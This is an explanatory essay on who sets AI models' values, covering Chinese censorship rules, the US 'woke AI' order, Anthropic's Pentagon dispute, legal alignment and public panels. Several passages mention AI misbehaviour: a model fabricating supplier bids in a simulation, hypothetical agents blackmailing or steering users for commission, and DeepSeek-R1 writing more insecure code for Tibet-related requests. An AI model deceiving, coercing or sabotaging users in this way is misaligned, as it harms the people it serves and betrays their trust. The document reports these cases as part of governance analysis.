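| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last requirement stops a company from making its model refuse all political questions, because the model must discuss China's history, political system and national heroes.

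Officials also test the models by asking them questions. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one company's model failed, and that the company got no clear explanation and spent months guessing what to change. A provider whose model fails can't launch its service, and regulators can suspend a service that later breaks the rules. For a Chinese developer, losing its home market is a far stronger sanction than a $1 million fine. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

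Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's refused 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. But the study can't fully separate the effect of China's 2023 rules from the effect of training on an internet that China had censored for decades.

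Political training may also have unintended effects. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of baseline tests, but in 27% when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that the increase was a side effect of the political training but couldn't prove it.

The rules exempt services that aren't offered to the public in China. But if a developer trains one model for users everywhere, the model used abroad also has the official values. Foreigners can sometimes remove them. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are open, to answer questions that the original avoided.

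### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. In it he criticised a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, when asked for pictures of them. The order covers only language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

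In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget required agencies to ask vendors for at least an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more, such as bias test results or the model's hidden instructions. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

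These demands are light compared with China's. No official grades models' answers, and a vendor can meet much of the neutrality principle by disclosing the judgements it has built in. But the order doesn't define neutrality, and its main example of ideological dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", is a partisan choice. An agency that dislikes a vendor therefore has wide discretion to find a violation.

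The order could also influence models that the government never buys, because training a separate model for one customer is expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in their models that autumn. The order may have been one reason, although ordinary customers don't want a partisan chatbot either.

### Anthropic's two limits

A much more serious dispute began when the US government wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on the use of its model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than the public gets. The terms allowed some uses such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, did not treat these limits as a danger. It granted Anthropic a top-secret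 security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

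On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it did not, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential.

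Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on non-military work. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March and was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). A day later Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

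### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws, and Congress assigned review of decisions under one of them to a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. Michael's memo was strong evidence of this, because he partly blamed the increased risk on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Nobody disputed that Anthropic couldn't change or shut down a model once the department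 was running it.

A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't change an old version of Claude, but it shapes every new version through training, and the department will need new versions. The majority also held that Anthropic lost its place because it refused an essential contract term, not because it had campaigned for AI safety.

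| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law describes | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the exclusion |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. Both courts may be partly right about motive. Refusing a contract term is an obvious reason to lose the contract, but it doesn't explain why an army boot supplier should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

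The majority's reading of the 2018 law is harder to defend. Every frontier developer shapes its models through training, so under that reading every one "manipulates" its product and could become a supply-chain risk whenever it disagrees with the Secretary. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" covers only deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside words like "sabotage". Her reading would exclude Anthropic's conduct, since the company had stated its limits openly.

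On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The department's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law stands until a court decides otherwise.

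### Who should have the veto

For people who worry about state power, Anthropic's refusal is a good example of a developer's values protecting the public. No statute specifically prohibited the government from using AI to analyse Americans' lives in bulk, so for a while a private contract provided some of the protection that legislation should have provided.

But Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" has some merit. If the leaders of another developer opposed American support for Taiwan and refused to let the military use their model to defend it, they would be using the same power as Anthropic's leaders, and many of Anthropic's supporters would be appalled. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty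 a vendor creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

That argument justifies changing suppliers, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do, but not trying to ruin the old one. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same treatment. If she is right, a condition of government contracts can become nearly as strong as a general command, without any vote in Congress.

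A developer's resistance is also weak protection if its competitors don't share its values. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Congress could settle the matter much better by deciding which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons are legal, because a law would bind every developer and the government.

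### Models that follow the law

The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on how it used Claude. Some lawyers and computer scientists want every model to meet the law's requirements as a minimum, whatever its operator or developer prefers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach legal alignment. Unlike most AI regulation, it applies rules to the model's own behaviour as well as the company's.

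Supporters of such laws argue mainly from legitimacy. In a democracy, voters choose the legislators, citizens can comment on proposed regulations, and judges must give reasons that a higher court can review. A company's employees write a model specification with few of these checks, although some developers have let members of the public help choose the rules. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from Apple's terms of service, which voters never approved as a guide to right and wrong.

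The law is also much more detailed than a specification, which might tell a model to "uphold fairness" and give a handful of examples. Courts have spent centuries deciding what counts as fraud, negligence or discrimination in particular cases, and have developed methods for interpreting vague rules and resolving conflicts between them.

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, compares the law to a coach who teaches an AI system how to behave, as well as an umpire who penalises its mistakes. He imagines asking ChatGPT to book a hotel room. Criminal law would stop ChatGPT from blackmailing the owner to get a cheaper rate. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, would stop it from choosing a worse hotel because that hotel paid OpenAI a higher commission. The second rule is especially relevant here because it protects the user from the developer's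 interests.

Combined with ordinary training methods, the proposal might work as follows for an AI agent that writes advertisements for a food supplement:

1. The developer decides which laws apply. Most laws don't bind AI systems, so it trains the agent to act as if it were a human employee in the customer's country.
2. Lawyers and engineers write scenarios from statutes and past cases. In some of them the most profitable advertisement is illegal, perhaps because it promises to cure arthritis.
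3. The agent attempts each scenario many times. Lawyers, or another model with access to the relevant law, grade the results, and training reinforces the lawful ones.
4. Once in use, the agent checks the customer's location and looks up the current rules in a database.
5. Testers give it new scenarios without telling it that they are tests. They record how often it breaks the law and how often it refuses a perfectly legal job.

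The last step needs the most work. Kolt and colleagues point out that most existing tests measure a model's knowledge of the law, not its compliance. The model that fabricated supplier bids in the vending-machine simulation could probably have answered questions about fraud correctly. Some legal concepts are also hard to apply to AI systems. Fraud, for example, usually requires an intention to deceive, and there is no agreed way to establish a model's intent.

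Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that legislators should impose legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights. They are particularly concerned about agents that work for governments. An official who wants to break the law today needs help from other people, and some of them will refuse. An agent that obeys every order would remove that protection.

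### Where the law is a poor guide

The law permits a lot of bad behaviour. American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a law-following AI agent could analyse it for them. Anthropic raised a similar objection to "all lawful uses". Kolt and colleagues accept the point, and describe the law as a "lower bound" that other values should supplement. But under present arrangements, the developer chooses those other values.

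Laws also differ by country. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany and legal in the United States. Developers can handle many of these differences by checking where the user is, but the user, the servers, the company and the people affected may all be in different countries. A harder problem is that a model that followed local law in China would have to uphold the core socialist values. Kolt and colleagues base their case on laws made by legitimate democratic institutions, so presumably a developer could ignore laws made by other governments. The developer would then have to decide which governments are legitimate, a far more political judgement than most in a model specification.

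Even democratic laws partly reflect who had the power to write them. Purdue Pharma, for example, helped weaken the warnings about its own product, and foreigners cannot vote in congressional elections, although American models affect them. A developer's specification has the same serious faults, usually in a worse form, because an unpopular law is easier to challenge than an unpopular rule in a company document.

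The strongest objection is that laws can be unjust. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 let American marshals order bystanders to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. Many citizens refused, and we now admire them for it, but a model that always obeyed the law would have helped the marshals.

One possible answer is to let models refuse to take part in something seriously wrong, even when the law demands it, but not to resist by lying, sabotage or other active lawbreaking. A model could then decline to track down a fugitive, but not hack the marshals' computers. This exception would lead to some mistaken refusals, and the developer would again have to decide what counts as seriously wrong. It is still worth having, because a mistaken refusal usually does much less damage than millions of copies of a model carrying out an atrocity.

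### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment makes it difficult for American governments to dictate what people say. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that public schools couldn't force children to salute the flag. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, it wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. If a chatbot's answers have the same protection as a newspaper's editorials, a general command like China's would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

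Courts haven't decided whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. A developer trains the model and a user asks the question, but no person chooses the exact words of the answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in *Moody* that the protection might be weaker when an AI system rather than a person decides which posts to remove. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties then settled, which ended the case.

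The government has more freedom as a customer, because it can generally choose what to buy. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't make organisations adopt a policy against prostitution in return for money to fight HIV, because the condition reached beyond the work the money paid for. By analogy, the government can probably use the "woke AI" order to require a neutral model for federal agencies but not for the public. That distinction will be hard to apply when a company sells the same model to both, and no court has ruled on it. The two Anthropic decisions also leave unclear how far the government may punish a company whose public statements and contract terms express the same beliefs.

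Laws that only require disclosure are less vulnerable to legal challenge, but courts can still block them. Governments can usually make companies state plain facts about their products. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It reasoned that the law compelled them to give opinions on controversial subjects. A law that made developers publish their models' values could face the same challenge. The Ninth Circuit is also considering a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A lower court refused xAI's request to block that law, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

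A requirement that models follow existing law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge most easily. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud or true threats, regardless of their source, or non-expressive conduct such as an agent emptying somebody's bank account. The requirement would be more vulnerable if legislators extended it to answers that a person could legally give, such as a false but sincere claim about history.

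## Public panels that write rules for models

A court might stop an American legislature from dictating a model's values, but a developer is free to ask the public about them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how a model should behave, and compared the results with their own model specifications. Such panels can include people who have never bought an AI product, and can consider questions too detailed for an election campaign. Daly (2026) points out in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI. So far, though, the companies have kept the final decision for themselves.

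### From a citizen's opinion to a model's answer

An opinion has to get through six stages before it affects what a model does, and the developer makes choices at each of them.

| Stage | What happens | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose participants | A survey company recruits a sample of the public | Which population to sample and whom to screen out |
| Gather statements | Participants propose rules and vote on them, or rank example answers | The question, the examples and which proposals to delete |
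| Find agreement | Software or researchers pick out the most widely supported rules | The scoring method and the cut-off |
| Write the specification | Staff merge duplicates and turn the rules into instructions | The final wording and what to leave out |
| Train | The model learns to prefer answers that fit the instructions | How much the instructions count against other training |
| Test | Researchers compare the new model with another one | Which tests to run and whether to release the model |

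One group of citizens proposed that "AI should be respectful". Researchers reworded this as an instruction to choose the most respectful response. In Constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic used, a model uses such instructions to choose the better of two responses, and training then makes the preferred kind of response more likely.

### Collective Constitutional AI

That proposal came from Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues say they believe this work produced the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

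The 1,002 participants roughly matched the American adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't match them by race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, open-source software in which people vote on short statements by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. They could add their own statements after voting on at least 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and suggestions they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

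They then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail, but no participant made this technical choice.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often listed bad behaviour to avoid.

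The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the other. It was less biased in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. People who talked to both models found them about equally helpful and harmless. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer. On survey questions about politics, the public's model matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

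These results are good evidence against the worry that public involvement makes a model less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct way to measure whether it followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The participants also never decided what the model should do when two of their principles conflict, so that was left to the model.

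### How Polis finds agreement

Polis doesn't just count votes. It sorts participants into groups that vote alike, then looks for statements that do well in every group. For each group, it calculates:

(agreeing votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It multiplies the results to get a "group-aware consensus" score between 0 and 1. The added numbers stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. If a group's only voter agreed, the group contributes 2/3 instead of 1.

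Suppose there are two groups, with 800 and 200 members, and everybody votes on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 800 | Agree in group of 200 | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 720 | 40 | 76% | 721/802 × 41/202 = 0.18 |
| Statement B | 480 | 120 | 60% | 481/802 × 121/202 = 0.36 |

Statement A would easily win an ordinary vote, but statement B ranks first on Polis. B has 60% support in both groups, while only 20% of the smaller group agrees with A. Polis multiplies the groups' results, so the larger group's enthusiasm for A can't make up for the smaller group's opposition. Neither statement would have entered the public constitution, where the cut-off was about 0.72, equivalent to roughly 85% support in each of the two groups Polis found there.

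*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is still a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this, but protects only minorities that are large and distinctive enough for the software to treat as a group. Suppose a rule would seriously harm 50 people who otherwise vote like the rest of the larger group. If all 50 vote against it and everyone else votes for it, the rule scores 0.93 and passes easily.

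*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such disagreements into the specifications of national AI models, with Denmark as the example. A panel would mark each rule as settled, contested or deliberately left open. Each contested rule would include a minority version and a record of who supported it and why. To qualify, a disagreement must survive an informed discussion, belong to a recognisable group and concern values rather than facts. The same people would draft both versions so that the minority's isn't worse written.

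Such a record would show whether one group kept losing. But the model still has to respond when a contested question comes up. It might present both views, follow the majority by default or ask a human. Beltoft and colleagues also propose some fixed commitments based on human rights, which would help the 50 people more than a record of their loss.

### What became of the public constitution

Anthropic trained the public's model as an experiment and did not adopt the whole public constitution. But when it trained its Claude 3 models in 2024, it included a principle from the project about respecting the rights of people with disabilities.

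In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution meant to teach Claude how to think as well as what to do (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that this document places Anthropic above the businesses and people who use Claude, and argues that its thoroughness makes questions look settled when they should remain open to democratic debate. This is a little harsh, because a model has to answer contested questions somehow, and a published constitution at least gives critics a text to criticise. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, raises the simpler objection that any AI company can amend its rules without anyone else's participation, and this is harder to answer.

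### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants read between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, each with four possible answers, then ranked the answers and explained their choices. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with participants' rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

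The 80% figure may be too high. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, partly with the help of another AI model, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to do with them. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the work, describes the main decisions:

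- **Adopted:** OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or topic it concerns.
- **Refused:** Many participants wanted more tailored political content. OpenAI thought the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale was too great.
- **Deferred:** A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and safeguards first.

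In both cases where OpenAI held back, the public wanted fewer restrictions than the company did. This is a reason to doubt that public panels will make developers more cautious.

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time and weren't asked to consider what would happen if millions of voters received personalised propaganda. But OpenAI designed the survey that way. A panel that had heard evidence about political targeting might well have agreed with the company, and the refusal would then have had public support. OpenAI also didn't check with participants that the final amendments reflected what they meant.

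In January 2026 OpenAI published the reasons behind participants' preferences. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. Some criteria contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted an explanation of the Islamic context.

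A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request. In a follow-up study with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored better on these criteria slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a modest result, though people often disagree with each other too. Hitzig and colleagues admit that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. The full version is more useful for holding OpenAI to account, because outsiders can see which opinions the shorter one left out.

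### Letting AI do some of the deliberating

Participants in these projects gave opinions but had little or no chance to discuss them. Discussion can change people's minds, but it takes time and trained facilitators, so researchers have tried to automate parts of it. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a group statement from participants' opinions and revises it after they criticise it. Participants often prefer its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026).

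Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. They asked 746 people to try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In one, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, they sent an agent in their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

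Most people preferred to take part themselves, but sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. For example, if people had rated the single system 4 out of 7 for satisfaction and direct participation 5, the agent would have scored 4.68.

This is encouraging for decisions that would otherwise involve no public discussion. It tells us less about real assemblies, because even the people who took part directly were talking to machines. The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions with simulated citizens, and found that an agent had more influence if its owner told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four rival models. Such a system could therefore favour people who can afford a better model or know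 how to instruct it. In an earlier test, agents that wrote a policy in their own words always agreed at the first opportunity, which is worrying because they are meant to represent people who disagree.

### What gave Ireland's assemblies force

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland has used them for some of its most divisive questions. It added a near-total ban on abortion to its constitution in 1983, and politicians were reluctant to reopen the subject. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge. Over five weekends the members heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision, and 64% recommended legalising abortion without requiring a woman to give a reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

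The assembly had influence because of the arrangements parliament had made for it. It had a fixed question, so politicians couldn't easily claim that it had strayed from its task. The government had promised to respond in parliament to each recommendation, so it could refuse only in public and with reasons. Only a referendum can change the Irish constitution, so the whole country made the final decision. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* attributes the public's acceptance of the result to fair selection and a transparent process. Those surely helped, but so did the chance for everybody who disagreed with the 99 members to vote against them.

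Assemblies achieve much less without such arrangements. An earlier Irish convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, and the government promised a referendum but never held it. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly's work, after the government had changed the wording. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected some of them, and parliament weakened others. The assembly's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it treated their proposals. The French recommendations were not binding, although One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, which advocates assemblies for AI, says they were.

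An AI developer could easily copy the first two Irish arrangements. OpenAI could ask an assembly whether its models should write political messages tailored to individual voters, and promise to publish a reasoned reply within 60 days. It could still reject the assembly's recommendation, but it would have to explain why to people who had studied the question.

A referendum is much harder to copy. In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% opposed the proposed changes, which included abolishing the votes. Facebook had a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1% and the company went ahead. Even with a high turnout, the vote would have excluded people who didn't use the site but were affected by its policies.

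### Who takes part and who sets the questions

A small panel can miss small groups. A purely random sample of 99 people has a 14% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they then have to decide which groups get them. OpenAI's global sample left out most of the world's population because participants had to read English. About a third of the participants lived in the United States.

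A seat on a panel doesn't guarantee equal influence. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that deliberation can reinforce existing imbalances of power because it rewards people who express themselves well. Language models could help less articulate members make their case, but the models have biases of their own. A good facilitator and payment for lost wages would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

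The sponsor's choice of questions may matter even more. Huang and colleagues gave participants 21 example statements to start with, a third of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They doubt that this affected the outcome, since participants soon had hundreds of other statements to vote on. Their choice of what to delete seems more important. They removed a participant's suggestion that "The AI should report illegal activity", because a new constitution couldn't give a chatbot the ability to do that. This was reasonable in 2023, but AI agents can now send emails, so whether they should report their users' crimes has become a serious question.

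An independent organiser would have less reason to avoid questions that embarrass the developer. It could also let participants add their own questions, and it could publish everything it deletes, with reasons. Huang and colleagues did release their anonymised data, so critics can check many of their choices.

### Countries that disagree

A single panel can't speak for people in Denmark, Senegal and the United States on sex, religion or politics. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore favours many legitimate centres of oversight over a single one. Each country or community could adjust a model's behaviour to its own values. Beltoft and colleagues similarly want countries to write constitutions for their own models rather than simply inherit an American company's choices.

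Local control works fairly well for matters that mostly affect the people who live under the rule. For example, Danes can decide how frankly a Danish model discusses sex without harming people in other countries. It works badly for pathogens and cyberattacks, because criminals would use the model from the most permissive country and the victims could be anywhere. Local control also lets a local majority mistreat a minority, and an authoritarian government could organise a panel that always agrees with it.

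Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, on how fast frontier AI should advance. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only for fear that someone else will leave first. Likewise, companies and governments might all prefer a slower race if they trusted each other to slow down. Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires inspections and a witness that every side finds credible.

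If they are right about what the companies and governments want, reassurance could work without a world government. But a government that would rather win the race than slow down along with the others isn't in a stag hunt, so a credible witness wouldn't change its mind. Even a willing government would probably care more about the inspectors' evidence than about an assembly's opinion.

### Making a panel's decisions binding

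One Project proposes the most ambitious binding system, a Global AI Assembly modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens chosen by lottery would decide which risks are unacceptable and what AI should be for. Expert staff would turn those decisions into technical standards. Governments would enforce the standards through existing laws, control of the advanced chip supply, and public shareholdings in AI companies.

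One Project cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping set AI rules", but helping to set rules is much less than deciding them. The assembly would also depend on governments that have so far struggled to agree on any binding rules for AI. As with the French climate assembly, the politicians who have to carry out its decisions could decline to do so. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published its proposals in July 2026, has the more modest aim of making citizens' deliberation a regular part of international talks on AI.

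A developer could bind itself sooner by giving an independent body a golden share, with a veto over changes to certain parts of its model specification, and requiring that body to follow a citizens' panel. Meta has already accepted narrower outside decisions. Its Oversight Board, whose members are mostly experts, can order the company to restore a deleted post but can only advise it on its general rules. Companies apparently find it easier to give up control of individual cases than of policy.

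Legislators could also require developers to put certain questions to an independent panel and publish a reply. This requirement would be easier to defend under the US First Amendment than a law that let the panel dictate a model's answers.

A panel with real power would attract people who want to manipulate it. Beltoft and colleagues simulated their own proposal and found that the constitution stayed stable even when half of the contributing citizens acted in bad faith, provided that 75% of the seats on the deciding committee went to people with good intentions. Real manipulators may be cleverer than simulated ones, but the result suggests that organisers should worry more about who sits on the committee than about who sends in suggestions. Choosing members by lottery helps because lobbyists can't cultivate them before the draw, though lobbyists could still try to influence the choice of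 expert witnesses.

Finally, somebody has to check that the model follows the panel's rules. If a panel forbids political messages tailored to individual voters, an auditor can ask the model for such messages in a thousand different ways and count how many it writes. But a rule that the model must be fair leaves the auditor to decide what fairness means, which gives the auditor much of the panel's power. A binding panel should therefore start with narrow questions whose answers outsiders can test.

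## Blockchain organisations, open networks and freely copied models

A developer that promises to obey a citizens' panel can break its promise. Some people hope to prevent this with a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in agreement so that no single owner can alter it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed rules automatically. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a body whose members vote through smart contracts. If a smart contract held a developer's money, the DAO's members could vote to withhold it even if the chief executive objected.

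Others trust copying more than voting. If anyone can download a model, people who dislike its developer's values can change the model and carry on without the developer.

### From proposal to payment

Suppose a DAO holds $50 million for an AI developer and pays it in instalments. A decision to pay the next $5 million might go like this:

1. A member with enough voting tokens submits a proposal. It contains an explanation for people to read and the exact code that will run if it passes.
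2. The smart contract records how many tokens each member holds at that moment, so nobody can vote, hand the tokens to a friend and have the friend vote with them again.
3. Members vote for several days. Those who don't want to study every proposal can delegate their votes.
4. The smart contract counts the votes and checks that enough tokens took part.
5. A waiting period gives members time to find mistakes in the code, or to sell their tokens and leave.
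6. Anyone can then trigger the code, and the money moves without a bank or company officer approving it.

Each vote on the blockchain costs a fee, so many DAOs hold their votes on an ordinary website and record only the result. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) point out in *Slaying the Dragon* that a DAO may then fail to honour the vote. Its members must again trust whoever carries out their decisions.

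### Money, access and the specification

Money is the easiest thing for a DAO to control because it can exist on the blockchain itself. In 2021 thousands of people gave ConstitutionDAO more than $40 million within days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution. It lost the auction, and its smart contract let contributors reclaim their money. But $40 million is about 0.6% of what OpenAI raised in a single funding round in 2024, and a frontier developer could easily do without a shareholder that small.

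Access to a model is harder to control. A developer could encrypt the weights and split the key among nine people, any five of whom could unlock them after a DAO vote. But those five could also unlock them without a vote, and whoever runs the unlocked model may be able to copy it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a different approach called Sentient GRID, in which anyone can download a model's weights, but the model gives worse answers unless a payment triggers an authorising signature. This could work for collecting fees from honest businesses, but it would be a poor safeguard against a criminal who can retrain the model to work without the signature.

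A DAO could also keep the official text of a model specification and allow changes only by vote. Arbitrum, a blockchain network whose DAO has managed billions of dollars, protects its own constitution this way. An amendment has needed a majority, participation by 4.5% of the voting tokens and at least 37 days. A similar rule would stop an AI company from quietly rewriting its specification overnight, but the company could still train the model on a different text.

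### Proposals for governing AI developers

People who want DAOs to govern AI often begin with the failures of corporations, as *The Alignment Problem* does. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) claims more specifically that DAOs would bring a wider range of moral views into AI research. It names two organisations, Algovera and SingularityNET, that used blockchains to make decisions and fund work on subjects such as climate change and precision medicine. Both chose their own projects and had no authority over OpenAI or Google.

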